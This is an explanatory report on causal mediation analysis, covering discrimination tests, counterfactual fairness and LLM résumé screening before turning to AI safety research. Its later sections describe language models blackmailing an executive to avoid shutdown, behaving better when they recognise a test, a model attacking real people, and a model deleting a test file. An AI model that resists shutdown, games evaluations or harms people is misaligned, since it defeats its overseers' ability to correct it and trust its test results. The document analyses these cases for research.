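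Pearl reads the test as a natural direct effect. With men as the reference and qualifications as the mediator, this effect measures how men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect measures how the rate would change if men had women's qualifications. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) applies the same test with women as the reference. The two direct effects can differ in size if employers give qualifications more weight for one sex than for the other.

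The doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately disadvantage a protected group. According to *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), the claimant first has to show an overall disparity in outcomes between groups. A common test is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The employer can then justify the disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria that the business needs, so this second step depends on which path produced the disparity.

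A gap in selection rates isn't always a causal effect. Nabi and Shpitser give a hypothetical example in which nearly all job applicants with a criminal conviction are men, and the employer favours men. If a trial assigned convictions at random, the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of applicants with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of those without. Without random assignment, the rates are 5.95 per cent and 5.15 per cent, so convictions seem not to matter.

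### Three hiring rules on one graph

Suppose sex affects hiring directly and through a licence that is useful for the job:

```
sex → licence → hired
sex → hired
```

Sixty per cent of men and 40 per cent of women hold the licence. The table compares three rules, with men as the reference.

| | Licence only | Biased | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for a man with, without a licence | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
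| Chance for a woman with, without a licence | 50%, 10% | 45%, 5% | 58%, 18% |
| Men hired | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Women hired | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| Total effect, in points | −8 | −13 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | −5 | +8 |
| Natural indirect effect | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The licence-only rule passes the Carson test, but sex still has a total effect on hiring. Women's hiring rate is 76 per cent of men's, which is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, so the employer would have to show that the job requires the licence. Under the offsetting rule, sex has no total effect on average, but the rule fails the Carson test because it treats a man and a woman with the same licence differently.

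Hiding applicants' sex removes only the direct effect. If the employer then treats everyone as it used to treat men, both the biased and the offsetting rule become the licence-only rule, and the gap is 8 points. Women gain if the old rule was biased against them and lose if it offset their disadvantage. Pearl makes the same point about a law that forbids employers to ask about sex. If nothing else reveals an applicant's sex, any remaining preference is the indirect effect.

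Direct discrimination can also be large when the total effect is small. In Nabi and Shpitser's invented data, the employer hires 6.1 per cent of men and 5.0 per cent of women, but men are far more likely to have a conviction. If men had women's conviction rate, the employer would hire 19.9 per cent of them, so the natural direct effect of being a man is 14.9 percentage points.

### Counterfactual fairness

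Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the prediction about each individual to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from everything known about them.
2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recompute everything that the attribute affects, including the prediction.

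If the result is uncertain, its probability distribution must stay the same. Because all paths count, this requires zero total effect for each individual, not just on average. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

The offsetting rule shows the difference. Suppose 40 per cent of people would get the licence whatever their sex, 40 per cent would never get it, and 20 per cent would get it only as men. Being a woman raises the chance of a job by 8 percentage points for the first two groups and lowers it from 50 to 18 per cent for the third. These effects average to zero, but the rule isn't counterfactually fair.

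Researchers dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The offsetting rule satisfies parity without being counterfactually fair, which shows at least that the modification is necessary.

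A simpler idea, fairness through unawareness, only keeps the protected attribute out of the inputs. Kusner and colleagues show how it can fail with an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be

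X = A + U

A price based on X alone does not use race but overcharges the group by 1 unit. A price based on X − A equals U, so it is counterfactually fair, but the insurer has to know each driver's race to calculate it. Race then has an indirect effect of +1 on the price through car colour and a direct effect of −1, which cancel. Two drivers of different races with the same taste for red pay different prices, so this price would fail the Carson test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison will show an effect of race, but they see no contradiction, because two people of different races with the same X have different values of U.

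The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year law school grades from a survey of 21,790 US students, and believed that race and sex influenced both entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They tried two substitutes for these variables: an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the first substitute, and 0.918 with the second. The loss of accuracy was modest, but the predictions are fair only if the assumed equations are right, and they concede that even experiments on every variable can't generally confirm such equations.

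### Forbidding some paths and allowing others

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the attribute as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) think this is often too strict (*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*). They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair. Under their definition, a decision about a person is fair if changing the attribute along only the unfair paths would not have changed the decision.

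Nabi and Shpitser likewise define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths. Disallowing only the direct path gives the Carson test, while disallowing all paths means requiring no total effect. They look for the probability distribution closest to the real data among those that keep the disallowed effect within chosen limits, and make every prediction from it.

The two methods differ in whether they use each person's own score. Suppose an unfair path lowers women's scores on a test by 5 points, and two women who are otherwise alike score 60 and 40. Chiappa and Gillam's method adds back the 5 points and bases its predictions on 65 and 45. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over possible scores, so both women get the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards fair information about each person, but their own correction depends on a model of how the attribute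 changed each score.

### When accuracy rewards unfairness

Designers may want to know before training whether a system's objective favours an unfair policy. Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive for this purpose. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would change the policy's decision in at least one situation. They prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the protected attribute has a response incentive.

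In their example, a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy.

```
race → high school → quality of education → grade
high school → predicted grade
gender → predicted grade
grade → accuracy
predicted grade → accuracy
```

To find possible response incentives, we delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information beyond the other observations, and then look for a remaining path from the attribute to the decision. Gender doesn't affect grades in this diagram, so we delete its arrow. A badly trained system could still use gender, but that wouldn't make it more accurate. We keep the arrow from high school, which leaves a path from race to the predicted grade.

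Race has no value of information here, although unfairness with respect to race is incentivised. A variable has value of information if the system could score higher by observing it before deciding. Once the system knows a student's high school, also knowing the student's race would not help it predict the grade. Race still affects which school a student attends, and so affects the prediction.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Eighty per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second attend good schools. Students from good schools later average 70, and other students average 60. The last column shows how much the mean squared error rises when the system isn't given the student's school.

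| What the system observes | Predictions | Average for first, second group | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 70 or 60 | 68, 64 | 0 |
| High school and race | 70 or 60 | 68, 64 | 0 |
| Neither | 66 | 66, 66 | 24 |
| Race | 68 or 64 | 68, 64 | 20 |

Adding race as an input alongside high school changes nothing. If we remove high school, everyone gets the same prediction and the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, because observing it would reduce the added error from 24 to 20. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might get this information through an unexpected correlation between race and its other inputs. The gap between the groups is 4 points both in the first row, where the system observes only high school, and in the last row, where it observes only race. The gap is entirely indirect in the first row and entirely direct in the last,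 so only the last row would fail the Carson test.

### Language models that screen applicants

Yu and colleagues tried to separate these paths in language models that score résumés. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to make sex, race, age, education, experience, names and home states relate to each other much as they do in reality. The résumés did not state sex or race. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job. Some read the résumé as text, and others read it as an image, with or without a photo.

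The study splits the total effect of sex into an effect through education and experience, an effect through name and address, and a direct effect that bypasses all of these. It calls the first path "business necessity" and the second "redlining". Its "natural indirect effect" is what this report calls the total indirect effect. Since the two groups of mediators may influence each other, the study changes them in both orders and averages the results.

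When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the text résumés of accountants, the estimates for being a man rather than a woman were as follows.

| Path | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Direct | +5.3 |
| Education and experience | +2.0 |
| Name and address | −6.2 |
| Total | +1.1 |

In 6 of the study's 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute, opposing direct and indirect effects left no detectable total effect. An audit that compared only average scores would have missed both effects.

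The direct effects are harder to interpret, however. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without photos and suggest that models infer sex or race from details such as names. But an effect through names belongs to the name-and-address path. The résumés were built only from the recorded variables, so once an applicant's exact name, state, education, experience and age are fixed, nothing else in the text should reveal sex. Because the study sorted first names into broad categories such as "male-typical" to make estimation feasible, some of the names' influence probably ended up in the direct effect. Yu and colleagues also say they haven't yet tested whether their method can recover a bias planted along a known path. The total effects and the comparison with photos are easier to interpret. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons,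 and a photo provides a route that bypasses the listed mediators.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, measured a different effect, the controlled direct effect averaged over the qualifications they tested. They made eight copies of each résumé, identical except for a block that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. The effect is a controlled direct effect because they set the qualifications themselves and held them constant in the analysis. It leaves out any effect that race, gender or disability has on a person's qualifications.

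The table shows how much more or less often instruction-tuned models chose each group, next to a summary of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers.

| Candidate | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with white | +9% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −6% | −41% |

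Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after this training, which adapts a model to human norms and preferences. Training increased the advantage of women by 396 per cent and of black candidates by 413 per cent, and the penalty for disability by 152 per cent. But it also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235 to 352 per cent. Much of the amplification may therefore come from trained models giving more weight to everything in a résumé. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight of education or experience.

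The direct effect also varied with the mediator. When a résumé contained no work experience, the trained models imposed a further penalty on women, black candidates and disabled candidates. A single average can't describe how the models treat applicants with unusual careers. The total effect in a real applicant pool would also depend on how much experience each group has. Under the Carson test, an advantage for women or black candidates counts as discrimination, just as a penalty does. Carson was white, and the court observed that the law protects persons, not classes.

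### Who decides which paths are fair?

A causal graph does not show which paths are fair. Nabi and Shpitser note that a physical fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting, so whether the path from sex through the test is fair depends on the job. Yu and colleagues likewise describe their division between qualifications and proxies as one plausible choice among several.

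A decision-maker can also reverse the court's choice by allowing the direct path and forbidding an indirect one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that wants to consider race directly, as affirmative action, while blocking the influence of race through culturally biased tests.

An employer that uses a simpler test still makes this decision. It accepts the path through the licence if it ignores sex but considers whether applicants hold a licence, and rejects that path if it insists on equal hiring rates. A path-specific rule requires the employer to state the choice, so that others can dispute it.

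### Can anyone change a person's race?

Defining an effect of race requires saying what changing a person's race would involve. It might mean changing how an employer perceives an applicant, or changing the applicant's ancestry, upbringing and neighbourhood. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann on the need to specify the change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that many traits which causal diagrams treat as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. If so, changing a person's sex while keeping "everything else" the same has no clear meaning.

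Kusner and colleagues reply that race is shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out at once. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they point to experiments that change only the name on a job application.

This reply works better for the direct effect than for the total effect. Wang and colleagues could change the stated race on a résumé and record what a model did, so the effect they measured is well defined whatever race is. To assess counterfactual fairness, we also need to know what schooling and test scores an applicant would have had as a member of another race, which we can't learn by editing a résumé.

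### Do causal rules make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of requiring counterfactual fairness. They consider people who all want a college to admit students likely to graduate, but who value diversity to different degrees or not at all. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants that meets some mild conditions, any counterfactually fair policy has a feasible alternative that all these people would prefer. The same holds for many path-specific rules. In their simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, a college that observes only race and test scores can satisfy counterfactual fairness only by admitting everyone with the same probability.

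The licence example shows why. Every woman with a licence would also have one as a man, so licensed women and licensed men need the same chance of a job. But a third of the licensed men would have no licence as women, so their chances stay the same only if unlicensed women have that chance too. Unlicensed men would also be unlicensed as women, so they must have the same chance, and the only rule left is a lottery that gives everyone equal odds.

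Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 300 jobs.

| Rule | Women hired | Licence holders hired |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 150 | 150 |
| Lottery among licence holders | 120 | 300 |
| Jobs for 160 licensed women and 140 licensed men | 160 | 300 |

Under the last rule, the employer hires more women and more licence holders than under the general lottery, so the rule is better for anyone who cares only about those two numbers. But licensed women have an 80 per cent chance of being hired and licensed men a 47 per cent chance, so the rule fails the Carson test. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the best policies in their setting apply a cut-off to each group. When the cut-offs differ, such a policy resembles the court's own example of discrimination, an employer with one standard for black workers and another for white workers. The lottery among licence holders passes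 the Carson test, and the employer can't hire more licence holders under any other rule, so the case against counterfactual fairness isn't necessarily a case against banning direct effects.

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out exceptions to the lottery result. If changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, a college could use cut-offs for each race that differ by that amount and still be counterfactually fair. The insurer's price of X − A works for this reason. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, because race is likely to affect different people's test scores differently.

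Their argument also assumes that a policy should be judged by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong to treat two equally qualified applicants differently may accept fewer good outcomes to avoid doing so. Even people who care only about results may distrust how the college measures them. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender that predicts defaults in a world where prejudiced employers turn away qualified people. Those people default more often because they have no job, so a lender that predicts accurately will refuse them loans as well.

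## Safety conclusions that mistook one effect for another

A safety conclusion mistakes one effect for another when it meets four conditions:

1. The conclusion depends on a particular effect.
2. The evidence measures a different effect.
3. The two effects differ in the case at hand.
4. Using the right effect changes the conclusion.

A case that meets all four criteria is a documented error. If a case meets the first two but nobody has shown whether the effects differ, it is a hazard, because the conclusion may still be true. Some cases involve a different kind of mistake, such as mistaking something that merely accompanies a behaviour for its cause.

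Earlier sections described several inferences that can fail this test: that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect, that reasoning is irrelevant because it doesn't mention a hint, that there is no influence because there is no incentive, and that treatment is equal because an attribute is hidden. The three cases below concern a model's motives, its behaviour when nobody is testing it, and the removal of its knowledge.

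### Blackmail and talk of survival

Lynch and colleagues (2025) published tests in which language models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) adapted one of these tests for four reasoning models. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a consulting firm. It learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose the affair, after reasoning that includes what look like statements of motive, such as "My primary goal is survival."

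To find out whether they affect the decision, Macar and colleagues collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each model. They let the model continue 100 times from each sentence and sorted the final responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then calculated three measures.

- **Counterfactual importance** is the sentence's total effect, estimated by comparing responses with and without the sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did for mathematics problems.
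- **Resilience** counts how many times the experimenter has to resample before the sentence's content stops coming back. A model that loses a sentence often writes something similar a few lines later, much as a backup head takes over from a missing one.
- **Counterfactual++ importance** makes the same comparison as counterfactual importance, but uses only continuations in which the content never returns.

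The first and third measures express the difference as a KL divergence. If p is the probability of each type of response without the sentence and q its probability with the sentence, the divergence is

KL = Σ over response types of p × ln(p / q)

The measure is zero when the sentence makes no difference. With only two types of response, a fall in the blackmail rate from 50 to 47 per cent gives a value of about 0.002, and a fall from 50 to 20 per cent gives about 0.19.

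Sentences about survival had a counterfactual++ importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more. The kinds of sentence had differed little on the simpler measure.

The result for planning sentences comes partly from how the third measure works. It selects continuations in which the sentence's content never appears, rather than preventing that content from appearing. A continuation that never contains a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the effect of the deleted sentence. The same selection should also exaggerate the importance of survival, because a model that accepts its shutdown is unlikely to mention survival. The figures for survival are tiny despite this bias, which makes them more convincing.

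An insertion experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding sentences about survival hardly changed the blackmail rate, whether the researchers took them from elsewhere or had the model generate them in context. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern did reduce blackmail when the model generated them in context, in some cases by 100 per cent, so the method can detect large effects.

Anyone who concluded from the transcripts alone that these sentences caused the blackmail made a different kind of mistake. The transcripts show that the scenario leads the model to write about survival, but they don't measure how that writing affects the blackmail. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", which invites such sentences.

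### What deleting a sentence can't rule out

The opposite inference is also tempting. If sentences about survival have almost no effect, it may seem that the model has no disposition to preserve itself, or that the disposition doesn't matter. But such a disposition could act by more than one path:

```
disposition → sentences about survival → blackmail
disposition → search for leverage → plan → blackmail
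```

Suppose a model with the disposition commits blackmail in 60 per cent of runs, and an otherwise identical model without it does so in 10 per cent. The disposition then raises the rate by 50 percentage points. If deleting the sentences about survival lowers the first model's rate to 58 per cent, only 2 of those points depend on the sentences, and the disposition would still be the main cause of the blackmail.

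Each deletion also leaves in place the emails announcing the wipe and any earlier sentences about survival. If several sentences are each enough to keep the model focused on its survival, removing one changes nothing. Small effects can also accumulate. In another experiment in the same paper, a hint's influence was spread across many sentences of the reasoning, and it usually rose gradually instead of jumping at any one of them.

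Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in current models. They add that a model working through a complicated situation usually has to write its goals down, so a goal that has no effect when written down is probably not important. This argument is reasonable but weaker here, because the model can read about the threat in the prompt whenever it needs to. They also write that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. Supporting that claim would require measuring the effect of the disposition toward self-preservation, which they did not do.

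The reverse inference is therefore risky. A more direct test would measure the total effect of the threat by removing the planned wipe from the emails and keeping the affair. Even then, the threat could work through two motives. The replacement system has different priorities from Alex, so blackmail would protect Alex's goals as well as its existence. Giving the replacement the same goals as Alex would help separate the two motives.

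### When a model recognises a test

Developers test models in invented situations to predict how they will behave in real ones. A model that recognises the invention may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is a mediator:

```
test scenario → recognition of the test → behaviour
test scenario → behaviour
```

The second path covers every other difference between a test and real use. For example, a test may be shorter than a real task, or it may offer an unusually easy chance to cheat.

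Take real use as the reference value, and suppose for illustration that the model misbehaves at these rates:

| Situation | Recognition | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Test | As in the test | 2% |
| Test | As in real use | 5% |
| Real use | As in real use | 12% |

The evaluator observes a rate of 2 per cent in the test and wants to know the real-life rate, which is 12 per cent. The total effect of testing is −10 points, of which −3 is the total indirect effect through recognition and −7 is the natural direct effect. Removing recognition from the test would give 5 per cent, which is closer but still too low. If the test offered more temptation than real life, removing recognition could make the estimate too high.

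Much of the published evidence measures only how often models recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes unprompted awareness, how often a model mentions a test without being asked, from prompted awareness, how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 72 and 11 per cent for its predecessor. Counting only mentions would have suggested that recognition was falling, when it had risen.

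In 43 per cent of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from readings of the model's internal states that it recognised the test and that this shaped a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, because neither rate measures the effect of recognition on behaviour. The rates are based on a judge's interpretation of transcripts, not on an intervention, and they don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

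A high rate of test recognition can still justify caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator can withhold a conclusion if there is a serious possibility that recognizing the test changes the model's behavior, but needs an estimate of that effect to conclude that the model is unsafe or to correct its score.

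### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes an attempt to estimate the effect. The team recorded the model's internal activations on pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an agent realises it is being tested and one in which it doesn't. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction in the model's internal space. The team then pushed the model away from that direction while an automated audit tested its behaviour. They did the same for directions representing sensitivity to monitoring and the habit of behaving differently when observed.

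The model, an early version of Mythos Preview, mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misbehaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without suppression.

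The intervention comes closest to measuring a total indirect effect, because the scenario is still a test and only recognition changes. It would measure that effect if it set recognition to the level it has in real use. But the team applied a fixed amount of suppression, chosen as roughly the most they could use without making the model produce odd outputs. Some recognition may have remained, so the small changes in deception and power-seeking don't show that recognition has little effect on them.

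The suppression may affect more than the model's recognition of a test. The team controlled for this with directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, which mostly had modest or nonsignificant effects. This control accounts for the general disturbance of changing the model's internal values, but not for any overlap between recognising a test and other useful judgements. In one example, the model refused to help buy uranium, and a tool that translates internal values into words produced a description of a safety evaluation "with escalating user manipulation". If suspicion of a test and suspicion of a user share a direction, suppressing the first will also make the model more trusting of malicious users. That could explain why cooperation with misuse rose most, in which case the increase would not be an effect of recognising the test.

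*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a baseline self-preservation rate of 33.2 per cent for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Pushing the model away from evaluation awareness lowered the rate to 22.4 per cent, but pushing it towards awareness also lowered it, to 27.0 per cent. If the intervention changed only awareness, and awareness affected behaviour in a consistent direction, one push should have raised the rate and the other lowered it. Side effects or random variation may explain why both lowered it.

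Researchers can also change whether a model recognises a test by editing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative. These drops are total effects of the added line, so they include any effect of reading it as a hint to behave. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test without the line, its 27-point drop understates the effect of recognising the test.

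The wording of such a line matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose use of a particular marker depends heavily on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced its use of the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An experimenter who used the deployment statement would have underestimated the effect. Prompts also changed the model's use of the marker more than internal directions did.

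If a model scores well on a test partly because it recognises the test, conclusions about real use drawn from that score may be wrong. The experiments show that recognition can change behaviour, but none of them measures how the same model behaves in real use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Comparing old and new models with recognition held at the same level would measure a controlled direct effect of the newer training. If the improvement largely disappeared in that comparison, recognition would be the better explanation.

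### "It thought nobody was real"

A model can also use its recognition of a test as an excuse for bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (spreading malicious code through software that others rely on) against real people outside the evaluation. In such situations the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so one might conclude that it would not attack anyone it had identified as real.

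This conclusion depends on how the model's belief that the people were simulated affected the attack, but the transcript shows only that the model stated the belief. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model's reasons for thinking that the people were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

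Asking a model directly may prompt it to consider something it had ignored while acting, so its answer isn't a perfect record of what it believed earlier. Even so, the result is strong evidence against excusing the behaviour on the basis of what the model wrote. As with the blackmail transcripts, the mistake is to treat a stated reason as a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

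In a similar case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file while its internal states suggested reasoning about how a grader would react. Anthropic was careful to state that it did not check whether this reasoning affected what the model did.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer their editing method, ROME, should change. Causal tracing restores clean activations in a run on a noised prompt. Because ROME works well, it was natural to think that an edit works best at the layer where tracing locates the fact.

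In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They edited each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

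They then tested how well each factor predicted success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained only 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from failures at that one layer, and little was left for tracing to predict. But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME alone. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance.

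Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute. Tracing measures an indirect effect of the prompt through a layer's output, but choosing which layer to edit requires the total effect of changing that layer's weights. The layer with the largest effect can differ between the two, even when both are measured correctly.

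This case meets all four conditions, so it is a documented error. The early-to-middle layers that Meng's team chose were still good places to edit, but the team's reason for choosing them was wrong. Someone who followed the tracing result for each fact would often have chosen a worse layer.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, without retraining it from scratch. Several unlearning methods first try to locate that knowledge in the model. Whether they involve the same confusion of one effect with another depends on how they search for the knowledge and on the criterion for success.

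*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to change in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing them by causal tracing or similar methods, which score a component by its effect on the output, often worked no better than updating the whole model. These methods tend to select components that turn a fact into an answer. Disabling those components leaves the fact in the model, so another kind of question may still bring it out.

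Guo and colleagues therefore targeted the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. For one dataset, they used path patching to find the components with a direct effect on the answer, then looked for MLP layers that influenced the answer through those components. This influence is a path-specific effect. Edits to these layers held up better both when the questions became multiple-choice and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half.

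In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance which weights would hold the knowledge. They trained models on the personal details of groups of invented people, and training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods and scored how well each method's changes targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The ordinary method that best suppressed email addresses scored 0.515.

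A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, which was expected because it could change only those weights. The more useful result is that it leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details, but the best ordinary method resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licences.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues, because the outcome is different. An edit succeeds if the model gives a new answer, and the edit can achieve this by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. Unlearning also has to prevent the old answer from returning after new prompts or further training, so it matters more whether the fact is still stored in the model. LACUNA shows that knowing the fact's true location can help, but not that causal tracing would find it. Boglioni and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found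 that targeting the weights chosen by localisation methods did not explain the success of unlearning.

Some work doesn't rely solely on where knowledge is stored to choose which weights to change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RMU, a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge that trains a chosen layer to replace its usual representation of a dangerous text with meaningless values. The method doesn't require the knowledge to be stored in that layer. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one factor in choosing which weights to change.

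Choosing weights by their traced effect on the output is risky when the knowledge involved is hazardous. The failures of this approach are well documented for ordinary facts, but the experiments above used only sports, general knowledge and invented personal details. Knowledge of how to carry out a dangerous procedure may be spread more widely through a model than knowledge of which sport an athlete plays.

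### A checklist

Before using a measured effect to support a conclusion, write down five things for the measurement and the same five for the conclusion. For causal tracing and editing, the list looks like this:

| | Causal tracing | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A layer's output, restored to its clean value | A layer's weights, changed permanently |
| Outcome | Probability of the true answer | Probability of a new answer |
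| Reference value | The output on a noised prompt | The original weights |
| Paths left free | Everything after the restored layer | Everything after the edited layer |
| Paths held fixed | Routes around the layer still carry the noised subject | None, so routes around the layer still carry the true fact |

Every row where the columns differ needs an argument for why the difference doesn't matter. Hase and colleagues removed some of the differences by editing the model to give the true answer on a noised prompt. Tracing then predicted editing success better than in any other version of the task, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. The causes still differed, because editing changes the weights and tracing changes a single output.
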